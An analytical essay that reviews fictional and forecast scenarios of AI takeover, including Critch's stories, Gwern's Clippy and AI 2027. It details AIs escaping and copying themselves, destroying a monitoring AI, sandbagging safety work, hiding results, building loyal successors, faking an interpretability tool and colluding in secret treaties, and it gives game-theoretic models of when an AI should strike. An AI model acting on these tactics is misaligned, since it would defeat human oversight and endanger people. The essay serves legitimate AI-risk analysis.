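If Critch is right, preventing AIs from merging would not be enough to prevent a catastrophe, and neither would shutting down any particular AI. Christiano disagreed about the cause. He argued that a company whose AI served its shareholders could automate just as fully and trade just as efficiently without using its resources to destroy the air they breathe. He therefore thought it would be enough, for avoiding this particular disaster, to have AIs that tried to do what their users wanted. Critch considers such AIs valuable but also wants to reduce the competitive pressure. They disagree partly about whether a company that spent some of its resources on protecting people would lose out to companies that didn't.

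A faster version of the story does include a deal between AIs. A company releases free bargaining software, and developers use it to build automated organisations that broker business deals. There are five of these after one month and dozens after two. By the second year, one has negotiated an end to nuclear weapons, partly by sending armed drones to pressure some of the leaders. Three of the organisations then start to cover the Earth with factories that build more factories. One of the three pulls ahead, but to avoid a conflict they agree to divide the Earth and the space above it into three cone-shaped sectors. Each fortifies its sector in case the others attack.

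This is much less than a merger and easier to achieve. The three AIs don't need to inspect each other's goals, because each can see whether the others' factories have crossed a border. They don't need to trust each other's promises either, as long as the fortifications work. The arrangement is weakest before the sectors are secure. Each factory builds about five more per day until it runs out of resources, so a lead of one day means roughly six times as many factories. Critch doesn't explain why the leader agrees to a division instead of waiting a few days and taking everything.

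The same essay describes a "flash war", in which two countries set up systems that automatically retaliate against any attack. One system malfunctions and the resulting war kills everyone. Hostility between AIs, or between the countries that use them, is therefore not necessarily good for humans.

### One AI that spreads as copies

The number of AIs changes much more in *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* (2022), a short story by Gwern Branwen. A researcher at a fictional company starts a routine experiment called HQU, which becomes far more capable overnight than anyone expected. HQU has read stories about an evil AI named Clippy, notices that its own situation matches them, and begins to act as Clippy would. It breaks into a badly secured website and copies itself there.

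At this point a single shutdown would stop Clippy. It doesn't know whether anyone has noticed its escape, so it chooses speed over stealth. It steals several hundred million dollars in cryptocurrency, rents computing power, finds a flaw in the Linux operating system and spreads to about a billion devices. Small copies run on phones and larger copies direct them. Branwen assumes that the copies all work together, so the enormous number of running copies still counts as one AI if AIs are counted by their goals.

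Clippy's one serious rival is LevAIthan, a huge, carefully designed AI at a US national laboratory. It consists of many smaller models, each less capable than a human, which must communicate in human-readable language. Its builders randomly replace some of the models with humans or older frozen models, so that secret messages between the parts would fail. These checks make LevAIthan safe but slow. It detects the attack and, after most of a day, tells its overseers to push the big red button. The overseers have no authority to do so, and start a second run to rule out a false alarm.

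Before they finish, Clippy attacks the site with hijacked drones, and LevAIthan's emergency systems respond by blowing up its own power and data connections. This is suppression, since Clippy removes its rival without offering it anything. An offer would have been risky because humans could inspect LevAIthan's internal messages. It would also have gained Clippy little, since the attack took few resources and LevAIthan had no time to defend itself.

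Less than a week after its escape, Clippy finishes training a successor, Clippy2, and makes 1,000 copies of it. So the story starts with two powerful AIs and ends with one collective, which kills humanity. Branwen based the technical details on existing research, but the plot depends heavily on HQU making an improbable leap in ability, security being poor almost everywhere, and the copies having no conflicts among themselves. It also depends on Clippy training its successor from scratch without losing control of the successor's goals, which the humans failed to do with HQU. Branwen doesn't explain how Clippy manages this.

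Joshua Clymer's *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years* (February 2025), which came out two months before *AI 2027*, also centres on one company's misaligned AI.

### Would the AIs fight each other?

Some fictional takeovers last days, but many introductions to AI risk describe an AI that spends years gathering money, knowledge and allies before it strikes. One sceptical argument is that the AI would not have years, because other AIs would appear in the meantime. If each AI wants to fill the universe with its own favourite object, a paperclip maximiser threatens a pencil maximiser as much as it threatens humans. Even an AI that makes metal paperclips and one that makes plastic ones would be enemies. On this view, misaligned AIs would fight one another, and only one of their goals could be achieved.

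Rivals could come from the AI's own developer, because companies update their software often and an update might slightly change the AI's goal. If version 1's goal is to make blue paperclips and version 2's is to make red ones, version 1 gains nothing from version 2's success. Version 1 therefore has to escape, sabotage the update or pretend to be the new version before the company replaces it.

A simple model shows the dilemma. Let P be the chance that an AI could defeat humanity if it attacked now, and let N be the number of AIs that would then fight over the prize. If they are equally strong, the AI's overall chance of winning is

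P / N.

Waiting raises P, because the AI gets stronger, but it also raises N. Suppose P starts at 1% and doubles every year, while N starts at one and grows by 50% each year. The AI should then wait about 6.6 years, until P reaches 100%, because waiting any longer only adds rivals. There are about 15 AIs by then, so its overall chance is nearly 7%. If the growth rates are swapped, the overall chance falls by a quarter each year, and the AI should attack at once, even though it has a 99% chance of failing.

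So weak AIs may be the most reckless. Because better AIs are coming, a hopeless attack now may still be the best option for an AI that improves slowly. Stronger AIs also have reason to hurry. When N grows by 50% each year, a plan that is half as likely to beat humanity is still better if it is ready more than 1.7 years sooner. If this is right, people should see a series of failed attacks, sabotage and AIs informing on each other well before any slow takeover succeeds.

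An AI could try to escape the dilemma by slowing the arrival of rivals. For example, it could provoke another AI into an attack that killed hundreds or thousands of people, so that frightened governments would restrict new AI development but keep the systems that seemed safe. The AIs could also pool their knowledge and destroy any AI that refused to join. This might be the worst case for humans, since the group would make fewer mistakes than a single AI.

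According to the sceptical argument, such groups would be unstable because striking first gives an advantage. In its example, two AIs, A and B, can either attack each other now or wait until they have defeated humanity. Each cell lists A's payoff first, then B's.

| | B attacks | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| A attacks | 20, 20 | 51, 10 |
| A waits | 10, 51 | 50, 50 |

Attacking is better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So they both attack and get 20 each, although they could have had 50 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma, the standard game theory example of two rational players ending up with a result that is worse for both.

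Several AIs might also ally against whichever was closest to winning. They could even help humans stop it, then turn on whichever AI took the lead next. Humans might survive for some time by playing the AIs off against each other.

### The reply that they would share

The AIs could bargain instead of going to war. If one wants red paperclips and the other wants blue ones, they could agree to a values handshake and make 70% red and 30% blue.

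A sceptic answered that two superpowers can't simply sign a contract that guarantees world peace, and that AIs would have the same difficulty. Each would keep looking for ways to take the other's share, and would expect the other to do the same. Defenders of the handshake replied that AIs, unlike humans, might be able to prove what they believe or intend, though nobody in the exchange showed that they could.

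Suppose that A and B in the table agree to divide the 100 points instead of fighting over them later. Without anything to enforce the deal, each will keep it only if its share is at least the 51 points that it could get from a surprise attack. Together they would need 102 points, so no division is stable. If a surprise attack were worth 49 points, an equal split would hold as long as each expected the other to keep it. A reliable penalty of two points for breaking the deal would have the same effect.

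The argument that the AIs would fight therefore assumes that a surprise attack is worth more than half the prize and that nothing can punish it. The sceptical argument for the second assumption is that only another AI would be strong enough to enforce a deal, and that AI would want to destroy both parties. But an enforcer that the AIs designed together might not have goals of its own.

The handshake is a good answer to the claim that rivals must fight to the death, but AIs that expect to share still have a reason to hurry, or to stop anyone from building more AIs. Whether ten equally strong AIs fight or share, each can expect about a tenth of the prize, minus any losses from war, so an eleventh AI would make the others worse off. The AIs that already exist may be most likely to make a deal with each other and suppress any that come later.

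### What decides between a fight and a deal

An AI's relative strength doesn't directly affect whether it should fight or make a deal. Suppose an AI has a chance p of winning a war that would destroy a fraction d of the prize. Fighting is worth p(1 − d) to it. A deal that divides the prize in proportion to the odds would be worth p, but there is some chance q that the deal is a trick that leaves the AI with nothing, which lowers its value to p(1 − q). Since p appears in both values, the AI should take the deal if q is smaller than d, whatever its odds of winning. It can accept up to a 30% risk of betrayal if war would destroy 30% of the prize, but only a 2% risk if war would destroy 2%.

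Whether AIs make a deal depends on both how well they can verify each other and how much they would lose in a war. AIs that are poor at checking each other might still make a deal to avoid a terrible war, while even AIs that are good at it might not bother if they would lose little by fighting. Unequal power mainly affects the expected losses, because a one-sided war is usually short. Clippy, for example, destroys LevAIthan in a single attack and loses almost nothing.

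Differences in growth are more dangerous than differences in strength. The faster-growing AI is willing to wait, while the slower one knows that any deal will look worse to its partner every month. Such differences are more common when new versions and new developers appear often, and less common when a few large projects progress at similar speeds. If building a powerful AI takes an enormous data centre, the many rivals that the battle-royale argument depends on may never exist. That argument is also weak if one AI can take over within months, before it has serious competitors.

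The threat of human intervention could lead AIs to keep a truce or to turn on each other. While people can still cut off electricity and networks, an open fight between AIs might get all of them shut down. Even AIs that intend to fight each other later therefore have a reason to keep a truce until humans have lost. But an AI can also expose a rival's plans to get humans to remove the rival, which also makes the informer look trustworthy.

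The AIs' choice among these options probably depends on what they expect people to do with the information. If humans would shut down only the AI that was caught, the others have a reason to inform on it. If humans would shut down all advanced AI, the informer would be shut down too, so silence is safer for all the plotters. Informing also works only if humans can understand the evidence, and Christiano's second story assumes they no longer can. An AI that wanted to betray its allies would do best to act early, while people could still check its claims.

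## AI 2027: one model with many copies, April 2025

On 3 April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, published *AI 2027*. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had previously worked at OpenAI. His shorter scenario from 2021 had correctly predicted $100 million training runs and sweeping American limits on chip exports. The other authors were Eli Lifland, a top-ranked forecaster; Thomas Larsen, a former AI safety researcher; Romeo Dean, a Harvard computer science student; and Scott Alexander, who rewrote the text in a livelier style. They wanted to make predictions concrete enough for others to dispute, and offered prizes for the best alternative scenarios.

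US Vice President JD Vance read the scenario, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), a review on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), praised the scenario's focus on recursive self-improvement, in which AIs speed up the research that produces better AIs.

Kokotajlo and colleagues disagreed about when human-level AI would arrive, and their median estimates ranged from 2028 to 2035. In the story, AIs take about a year to go from doing most of a research engineer's job to beating humans at everything. They thought this could plausibly go five times faster or slower, so it might take ten weeks or five years.

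AI 2027 mostly follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that uses each of its models to help build the next. DeepCent, its Chinese rival, has half as much computing power and is about two months behind when OpenBrain builds Agent-4.

| Model | First appears | Copies | Relation to OpenBrain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-3 | March 2027 | 200,000 | Misaligned, but not plotting |
| Agent-4 | September 2027 | 300,000 | Plots against the company |
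| Agent-5 | November 2027, in the race ending | 400,000 | Works for Agent-4 |

### How the copies come to act together

Holden Karnofsky had warned about armies of copies three years earlier, in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022). The argument rests on the fact that training a model takes far more computing power than running it. Karnofsky assumed that training the first human-level AI would take 10³⁰ calculations and that running one copy would take 10¹⁴ per second. The computers that trained the AI could then run it for

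10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds,

or about 300 million years. Its owner could therefore run roughly 300 million copies for a year each, which is about 6% of the world's working-age population. These AIs would not need to be smarter than people to be dangerous, if they all worked together against us.

Karnofsky assumed that the copies would work together and discussed how only in a footnote, where he suggested that they could email each other. This was a reasonable simplification for an essay about whether such an army could win, but the essay gives no reason to expect the copies to be on the same side.

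In *AI 2027*, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 think about 50 times as fast as humans. Together they do as much thinking as 15 million people. That is a twentieth of Karnofsky's figure, but the scenario does explain why the copies cooperate.

Training explains part of this. OpenBrain gives Agent-3 tasks in which a thousand copies work on the same research problem with a few hundred chips, and scores them on what they achieve together. Agent-4 starts as a copy of Agent-3 and then trains in giant simulated companies staffed by its own copies. This training seems to matter, since large organisations made of Agent-2 copies don't work very well.

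Joint scores could produce cooperation among copies of a model more reliably than team bonuses do among humans. A selfish employee can gain from taking credit for a colleague's work, even if the team suffers. But all the copies share one set of weights, so if one copy learns to steal credit in training, the rest do too. They then get in each other's way and the joint score falls, so training tends to discourage the habit.

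The copies also share memories. An ordinary language model that reasons in many steps has to write out its reasoning in words or parts of words, each of which carries only about 17 bits of information. From Agent-3 onwards, OpenBrain's models can instead pass long lists of numbers back to themselves, which may carry over 1,000 times as much. Their long-term memories are also lists of numbers. Some memory banks are for a single task, and others can be shared by all the copies a company uses. One copy can therefore use what another has learned, and humans can't read the memories they share.

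As of April 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues knew of no leading company that used this method in its best models, and guessed that the gains were still too small to make it worthwhile. They expected this to change by April 2027. They wrote that if the first AIs to automate AI research still think in mostly honest English, misalignment will be much easier to notice and the story should be more optimistic.

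Individual copies accept shutdown because OpenBrain starts and stops them constantly, and any that resisted would disrupt the work. The collective tries to survive because influence and computing power help with everything else it wants, and because groups that seek them tend to outcompete groups that don't. The same reasoning applies to divisions within the collective, which could compete for chips as departments in a company compete for budgets.

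### Would the copies want the same thing?

Training may make the copies cooperate without giving them a common goal. Goals can be indexical, meaning that they refer to the agent that holds them, as with the climber who wants to stand on Kilimanjaro in person. The copies' indifference to shutdown rules out only one such goal, their own survival. A copy might still want its own report to get the top score. It could accept deletion once it had the score, but until then it would have a reason to hide useful results from the other copies.

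Agent-4 seems vulnerable to this problem. Its drives include doing impressive research and pleasing automated graders, and each copy could want to do these things itself or want the copies to do them as a group. Scoring the copies jointly favours the group version, but only in situations similar to training, which never covered how to divide the world's factories among copies.

Different memories could also divide copies that have the same goals. Suppose the copies in charge of security have read the safety team's messages and expect OpenBrain to shut Agent-4 down within days, while the copies doing research think everything is going well. The security copies would want to act at once, and the research copies would want to wait. A shared memory bank helps by giving both groups the same evidence.

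The collective can change its mind even though its copies share memories. Kokotajlo and colleagues note that Agent-4 goes through about a decade of its own history in two months, which gives new ideas time to spread and change. Agent-4 also starts with conflicting drives and has not worked out which of them it would endorse on reflection. Copies might reach different answers if they thought about this separately. If they thought about it together, they might all adopt a goal that none of them started with. The collective would then still be united, but a plan it made in September might no longer suit its goals in November.

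Agent-4's copies don't have to agree about the distant future to build a successor secretly, since every faction would lose if OpenBrain retrained them. But the plan would stay secret only if very few copies defected. If one copy in 100,000 preferred to confess, Agent-4 would have three informers, and one with good evidence might be enough to expose it. The case in *AI 2027* that the copies would stay united is therefore strongest while they face a common threat, and weaker after they win.

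It is also uncertain what the copies want. AI 2027 describes an Agent-4 that cares about human preferences about as much as most people care about the preferences of insects, but says it is quite plausible that a real Agent-4 would care about humans to some extent. If some copies acted on this concern and others did not, those that did could become the informers that the collective has to avoid.

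### The handover to Agent-5

By October 2027, OpenBrain's safety researchers have reasons to distrust Agent-4. Its work on some safety problems improves when they add random noise to its network, as if it had been deliberately doing that work badly. Tools that monitor its internal activity also suggest that it thinks about deception and takeover more than its work requires. Neither finding is conclusive, and a committee of company leaders and government officials has to decide whether to keep using it. One of the scenario's two endings begins with a 6–4 vote to keep using it, and the other with a 6–4 vote against.

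In the race ending, the committee keeps Agent-4 running, and Agent-4 continues designing Agent-5. Agent-4 faces the same problem as its makers, because it needs to build a more capable AI that will do what it wants. It also doesn't know exactly what it wants. Agent-4 avoids most of this difficulty by giving Agent-5 the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4. Agent-5 is meant to gather power and remove threats so that the Agent-4 collective can grow and flourish however it chooses, and the two can settle the details later.

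Kokotajlo and colleagues give several reasons why Agent-4 might succeed where humans failed. OpenBrain has about ten human alignment researchers with access to the project, while Agent-4 has hundreds of thousands of copies, each better at AI research than any human. Agent-4 can also consider designs that contain copies of itself. Humans could similarly put people inside the system, but this would be far too slow. And Agent-4 can do most of the research openly, because making an AI loyal to Agent-4 requires much the same science as making one loyal to OpenBrain.

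The main breakthrough is in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal parts produce its behaviour. Agent-4 starts with tiny networks, on which experiments take so little compute that it can run huge numbers of them. It works out which methods still succeed on larger networks, then applies them to itself. It then replaces much of its tangled circuitry with long but readable computer code, and the result is Agent-5. This makes the new AI easier to design. It also makes it smarter, because training often leaves a network with many narrow tricks where one general method would work better.

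These advantages don't guarantee success. Even with plenty of workers, Agent-4 may be unable to tell a loyal design from one that only looks loyal. OpenBrain's researchers failed because they couldn't make this distinction. The story depends on interpretability solving this problem within about two months. The goal Agent-4 chooses for Agent-5 helps only partly. Agent-5 has to protect whatever Agent-4 turns out to want, so if Agent-4's copies came to disagree, Agent-5 would have to decide which to serve.

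Agent-5 is a new AI if the test is whether it and Agent-4 would each accept deletion so long as the other succeeded. If the design works, Agent-5 would let itself be deleted whenever that helped Agent-4. Agent-4 would not give up its collective for Agent-5, since it built Agent-5 to protect that collective. For the humans, however, the two are one opponent. OpenBrain uses Agent-4 to help monitor Agent-5, but Agent-4 sides with Agent-5 against the humans. Critics soon questioned whether Agent-4 would trust Agent-5 this much.

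In the story, OpenBrain runs 400,000 copies of Agent-5, linked by a common memory bank. Some government users get small, separate clusters of copies with extra training to keep secrets. That training could have made these copies loyal to their users, but they remain loyal to the wider collective.

Agent-5 also has to stay united for much longer than Agent-4 did. Its copies think about 200 times as fast as humans, so six months contain

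200 × 0.5 = 100 years

of their history. The authors say that institutions could rise and fall in that time and new ideologies could spread. Yet Agent-5 keeps the same goal, and in 2029 it still represents Agent-4's interests when it helps design Consensus-1, the joint successor of the American and Chinese AIs. The best defence of this is that Agent-4 built Agent-5's goal deliberately, whereas its own drives were a by-product of training. If a human institution kept its founder's aims for a century, it would be unusual.

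### Locking the shared memory

In the other ending, the committee votes to slow down. OpenBrain keeps Agent-4 running at first but locks the shared memory bank, so the copies have to message each other in English on Slack, where weaker models can read everything they send. Many copies have to invent new lies to support what Agent-4 told the humans earlier, and the researchers use the lies they find to train a better lie detector. The company had ignored its older detectors because they produced so many false alarms.

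OpenBrain also brings in several dozen outside researchers, which gives it five times as much alignment expertise. They isolate copies of Agent-4 saved one week ago, two weeks ago and so on, and ask each the same questions about its interpretability research. Every copy claims that the work is too complicated for humans to understand. This is the simplest lie, so the copies can all choose it without communicating. But the researchers are experts in the subject, and when they ask about the details, the copies contradict each other. The researchers also check Agent-4's older statements with the new lie detector and discover that it has mostly solved interpretability and was hiding the results to control its successor. OpenBrain then shuts it down.

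The method works because copies that tell the truth will usually agree without any planning, while copies that lie need to invent the same details. Identical weights help them do this. Two copies with the same memories, asked the same question, may well make up the same answer. Suppose they match 80% of the time, and that each question is independent of the others. The chance that they match on all of 20 questions is

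0.8²⁰ ≈ 1%.

If they match 99% of the time, the chance is 82%, and the researchers would probably need hundreds of questions. Questioning versions from different weeks therefore helps, because their memories differ. But those versions might also disagree without lying, because the older ones know less. To tell lies from ordinary differences, the researchers should also ask about topics on which Agent-4 has nothing to hide.

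The researchers must also be able to follow the answers. In the story, Agent-4's discoveries are difficult but not completely beyond them. If only another AI could understand the details, humans would have to trust that AI to find the contradictions. The copies must also not have prepared a detailed cover story. They could have agreed on one while they still shared a memory, and the saved versions might then have repeated it.

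The features that keep the copies united while they plot also make it harder to persuade one to betray the others. Police who question suspects separately often offer each one a lighter sentence for confessing, but this would be much less useful here because a copy that doesn't mind shutdown has little reason to save itself. Copies with indexical goals would be easier to bribe, because the researchers could offer one of them something that the others would not get.

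One reader objected that Agent-4 should have acted before the lock, since it ran OpenBrain's cybersecurity, knew how the company tested for misalignment, and could probably have worked out that the researchers suspected it. A co-author of the scenario replied that Agent-4 might be much better at AI research than at office politics, that an early escape would have been very risky, and that the committee might have decided out of Agent-4's sight. The reader answered that engineers would have to plan, write and test the lock, which would be hard to hide from the AI guarding the network. The co-author called this the best objection the group had received, and said that no AI player in its tabletop exercises had tried the countermeasures the reader suggested.

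The objection is strong because the lock only works as a surprise. The race ending partly answers it, since Agent-4 keeps the committee on its side there, but this makes the slowdown ending look less likely. In its next scenario, AI Futures Project dropped the easy shutdown and wrote about an Agent-4 that resists. AI 2027 had also expressed doubt that events would get as far as a vote, because it was very plausible that nobody would notice the plotting.

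Locking the memory only partly splits the copies. They can no longer carry out a complicated plan together, but their goals have not changed, and they all still tell the same first lie. They would gain by reuniting and would have little trouble trusting one another, so they might resume the plot if someone unlocked the memory. OpenBrain avoids this by shutting Agent-4 down before it can recover.

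The company then builds some separation into the replacement, Safer-1. It has to reason in English, without the private memory format. For large tasks, one copy makes a plan, another explains it and a third carries it out. Like the checks on LevAIthan in Branwen's story, these measures make plotting harder and the AI less capable. Agent-4 could speed up AI research 70-fold, while Safer-1 at first speeds it up only 20-fold. Safer-1 is still misaligned, but humans can usually read its plans.

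### Six American projects become one

OpenBrain loses its lead over DeepCent when it slows down, and the US government tries to compensate with more computing power. Officials had drawn up a plan in August 2027 to take over the trailing companies' data centres. In the slowdown ending, the president closes the five trailing projects, which brings OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power to 50%. American companies together have about 70%, but the remaining chips are in small clusters, needed for essential work or too hard to secure.

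The companies' leaders must consent to this merger. They agree not to sue and accept token payments for their computers, and in return some of them get seats on the committee that controls OpenBrain. The full committee of five to ten technology executives and as many government officials must approve any change to the rules OpenBrain's AIs follow.

The number of advanced American projects therefore falls from six to one without any bargain between AIs. China has already consolidated its AI work in a similar way. From mid-2026, its government brings the country's best researchers into a group led by DeepCent, and by the end of the year the group's companies share model weights and divide work among their data centres.

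Consolidation gives OpenBrain five times DeepCent's computing power, which can allow a more cautious approach. It also removes other companies' AIs, which might have helped to check OpenBrain's. Safer-1 comes from the same original training as Agent-2, and an AI from another company might have been less likely to share its flaws. The larger American lead also alarms China, which considers going to war if it can't get a mutual slowdown.

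In July 2026, Axios reported that the AI Futures Project, which published AI 2027, had proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, partly by slowing research and making AI companies more transparent. The group also proposed spreading power across more companies and countries.

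## AI 2027: rival AIs design a joint successor, April 2025

By 2028, two AIs matter in each ending of *AI 2027*, one American and one Chinese. They make a deal and design a new AI, Consensus-1, to carry it out. Consensus-1 kills almost everyone in the race ending, but in the slowdown ending people survive and mostly prosper. The outcomes differ mainly because both of the original AIs are misaligned in the race ending, while the American one shares its overseers' goals in the slowdown ending.

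### The race ending: allies first, then one AI

In August 2027, American intelligence agencies worry that a rogue AI might escape and ally with a foreign adversary for protection. In the race ending, Agent-5, the AI that Agent-4 built to serve it, never needs to escape, and it allies with the adversary's AI rather than the adversary itself.

DeepCent-2 is only mildly superhuman in early 2028, but it works out what Agent-5 is doing because it would do the same if it had the chance. The two AIs have somewhat different goals, so they have to negotiate, and they agree to support each other's interests against the humans. Kokotajlo and colleagues don't describe the terms of this alliance or explain what would stop either AI from breaking it.

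Agent-5 then tells the US military that China is using DeepCent's models to build new drones, hypersonic missiles and the means for a nuclear first strike. It promises that within a few months it can provide weapons that resist all of these. In Beijing, the Chinese AIs make the same argument about America. The American generals put aside their discomfort about taking humans out of the loop, and both countries set up lightly regulated special economic zones where AIs plan the factories. By the end of 2028 the zones make a million robots a month.

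An alliance like this needs little trust. Neither AI hands anything over to the other, and each gets factories and weapons from its own government as long as the other looks threatening. Exposing the plot would also be risky for either AI, because its own government might start to suspect it too. But each AI could use its weapons against the other as well as against people.

By 2029 there are insect-sized drones that can poison soldiers, bird-sized drones that hunt the insect-sized ones, and new missiles that are harder to intercept. As a way out of the arms race, America's Agent-5 and China's DeepCent-2 propose that both countries retire them and install a single successor, which the governments expect to want both countries to flourish. The two AIs design this successor, Consensus-1, and its hardware together. America replaces all the chips that run Agent-5 in a public ceremony, under international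 monitoring, and China does much the same.

The governments could have made their own treaty earlier. In November 2027, China offered unprecedented concessions in exchange for a pause, but the US president rejected the offer because America was winning.

Kokotajlo and colleagues write that December 2027 was probably the last month in which humans had any plausible chance of keeping control. The AIs make their deal more than a year later, so the merger is not what defeats the humans. The AIs merge to avoid having to fight each other. The arms race may have made the deal more likely, since two AIs gain more from avoiding a war when it would destroy more.

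The merger leaves people with no AI that might have a reason to turn against Agent-5. Consensus-1 has no rival, so it can wait. It spends months gaining people's trust and building factories around human settlements. In mid-2030 it releases a dozen biological weapons, lets them infect almost everyone unnoticed, and then triggers them.

### The slowdown ending: a secret deal behind a public one

In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and builds a series of more transparent AIs, leading by April 2028 to Safer-4, which is far smarter than any human. DeepCent, which had no time to slow down, chose an alignment method that everyone involved thought would probably work. It failed, and DeepCent-2 is misaligned.

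Human diplomacy has failed by then. In December 2027 the two governments consider a pause, a joint research project and an international inspection agency. They do nothing, partly because neither wants to be seen giving in and partly because neither is convinced the technology could detect cheating by the other. In February 2028 the president decides to try to win outright.

In July, DeepCent-2 approaches Safer-4 without telling the Chinese government. It admits that it is misaligned, in terms it can deny if the message leaks. Kokotajlo and colleagues suggest it might do this through public writing, using euphemisms that Safer-4 would understand but humans would not. DeepCent-2 doesn't care about China. It wants to gather power, chips and certain kinds of information, and to work on interesting research tasks forever. Safer-4 replies that its own alignment training succeeded, and that it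 will one day help its American masters fill the universe with colonies.

The AIs settle the terms quickly, by something closer to a game-theoretic calculation than to a negotiation:

- Safer-4 gets the rights to most of the resources in space, because its side is stronger, and DeepCent-2 gets the rest.
- Safer-4 can do more or less what it likes with Earth, which DeepCent-2 doesn't much care about.
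- If Safer-4 wants to replace the Chinese government with an American puppet, DeepCent-2 will allow it in return for an extra few percent of the resources.

The bargain is easy to reach partly because the AIs want different things. DeepCent-2 loses almost nothing it values by giving up Earth, which is what Safer-4's overseers care about most.

The AIs also write a public peace treaty, which gives both countries nearly everything they want. Kokotajlo and colleagues call it a decoy. The machinery Consensus-1 uses to enforce the public treaty will also secretly enforce the private one. Safer-4 reports the whole discussion to the White House, while DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only about the public treaty.

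The White House could in theory warn China. By then AIs might be able to build excellent lie detectors, and American officials could take a test to show they were telling the truth. But China would not trust a detector built by American AIs, and DeepCent-2 could sabotage a Chinese one. The White House also has little reason to try, since it gains so much from the secret deal.

China's government finds out in about 2030, when pro-democracy protests break out and its AI systems sabotage its attempt to suppress them. A bloodless coup aided by drones follows, leading to elections. The American and Chinese AIs had been planning this for years. Safer-4 is "aligned" here in that it serves the American committee that controls it, but it can still conspire against other governments.

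### Blended values or a treaty enforcer

Consensus-1 has the same name in both endings but a different job.

| | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| Parents | Agent-5 and DeepCent-2, both misaligned | Safer-4, aligned, and DeepCent-2, misaligned |
| Job of Consensus-1 | Pursue a compromise between its parents' values | Enforce the treaty between its parents |
| Who knows the real terms | The AIs | The AIs and the White House |
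| What happens to the parents | Consensus-1 replaces them | Unclear |
| What happens to people | Almost all die in 2030 | They survive under a US-led world government |

Kokotajlo and colleagues present these designs as two ways to do the same thing, but they can go wrong in different ways.

An AI with blended values needs a rule for combining them. A weighted sum of two goals can put all the resources toward one of them, as in the paperclips and thumbtacks example. Blending is harder still for Consensus-1, which has to combine DeepCent-2's goals with goals that Agent-4 may not have worked out yet.

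A treaty enforcer avoids much of this. If the treaty gives each side a fixed share of space, Consensus-1 only has to know where the boundary is. Each side can change its mind about how to use its share. Disagreements about facts also matter less, because each AI can act on its own beliefs with its own resources.

But the treaty has to cover situations that nobody has thought of, possibly for billions of years. For example, it might have to define what counts as an attack with a weapon that nobody has invented yet. An AI that shares its parents' values could use its judgment in such a case, while an enforcer has only the terms and whatever rules its parents gave it for interpreting them. If the parents survive, each also has an ongoing reason to look for loopholes, and the enforcer has to stay strong enough to stop them.

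The text leaves something unexplained in each ending. In the race ending, Consensus-1 turns the surface of Earth into "Agent-4's version of utopia", covered in laboratories and data centres, with human-like creatures who sit in offices approving of everything. This outcome seems oddly favourable to Agent-4, since Consensus-1 is a compromise between two AIs. Kokotajlo and colleagues explain in a note that the Chinese AI is represented there too, but they left out the details because these didn't seem important.

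The details would show what kind of bargain the AIs made. DeepCent-2 might have given up Earth for a larger share of space, as it does in the slowdown ending. A badly designed blend might have favoured Agent-4. Or the two AIs might have such similar tastes that one utopia suits both, which is plausible because both like doing research. But similar tastes could still lead to conflict if each AI wants to do the research itself, because they would then compete for the same chips.

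The slowdown ending leaves unclear how many AIs there are. In July 2028 the AIs plan hardware that can run only Consensus-1, but in August the factories are preparing to make chips that can run only "treaty-compliant AIs", in the plural. By 2029 people are asking for guidance from Safer-∞, an ever-evolving descendant of Safer-4, and in 2030 there are still superintelligent AIs on both sides of the Pacific.

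If the new chips run only Consensus-1, Safer-∞ has almost no hardware to run on. Safer-∞ can use the chips if they run any AI that obeys the treaty, but then the two parent AIs would continue under the supervision of a third, which is not really a merger. This second reading fits the later events better, and the parents also survive in the version of Consensus-1 that AI Futures Project published in 2026.

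### How the chip replacement works

The two AIs in the slowdown ending don't trust each other at all, and both know it. Swapping software would not reassure them, because Safer-4 could delete itself in front of inspectors while keeping a copy of its weights on a hidden drive. They therefore plan to take away the hardware that such a copy could run on.

1. The two AIs design Consensus-1 together, so each can examine it before it runs anywhere. Its duty to enforce the treaty takes precedence over any later orders and any attempt to retrain it.
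2. They design chips that will run only treaty-compliant AIs and that reveal any tampering.
3. Chip factories switch to the new design.
4. Each country replaces its old chips in stages. Both are due to finish at about the same time, so that neither can gain by backing out. They can replace the most important chips early, which makes cheating costly sooner.
5. Each country checks the other's progress through international inspections.
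6. Once a large majority of the chips on both sides run the new AI, it protects the treaty by itself. A country that wanted to attack the other would first have to win a civil war against its own machines.

Kokotajlo and colleagues describe similar hardware in an appendix on treaties between governments. A secure box holds each chip and a device that checks what the chip is doing. Both countries help design the box and supervise its installation, and inspectors return regularly to look for tampering.

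Each country can easily hide a few data centres of old chips, but the inspectors don't have to find them all. After the replacement, the joint successor AI running the rest of that country's infrastructure has a duty to search for them and expose them.

A simple freeze, in which both countries switch off their chips, would be easier to verify but more vulnerable to hidden data centres. A secret cluster with 5% of the original computing power could still do research at roughly 5% of the original speed, so it would eventually get ahead if everyone else had stopped. It can't compete with large data centres that keep working on treaty-compliant AIs.

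The hardest steps are probably the design of Consensus-1 and the chips, because either AI could hide a flaw in them. Earlier in the race ending, Agent-5 builds OpenBrain a fake interpretability tool, which gives accurate results in every test case but falsely reports that the model's thoughts are harmless. DeepCent-2 has to be sure that Consensus-1 is not a similar trick, even though Agent-5 is much more capable than DeepCent-2.

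In the slowdown ending, the AIs also have to hide their secret deal from the Chinese government. Each AI needs to see clearly that Consensus-1 will carry out the deal, but Chinese engineers, who might use older models to check Consensus-1, must not notice. These aims conflict because making Consensus-1's goals clearer to the AIs that designed it also makes them easier for anyone else to read.

The protection against retraining is a disadvantage for humans even if everything goes to plan. Wei Dai had pointed out that an AI built to accept human correction could not easily merge with one that wasn't. Safer-4 avoids this problem by helping to build an AI that people can't correct on the matters the treaty covers. If the treaty contains a mistake, the White House may be unable to fix it later.

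### What if one side defects halfway?

The deal is most vulnerable before the new chips outnumber the old ones. Kokotajlo and colleagues consider a side that defects when the replacement is 30% complete. That side would have to fight all of its adversary's infrastructure and, at the same time, the 30% of its own that already runs treaty-compliant AIs. They conclude that breaking the treaty would be extremely risky.

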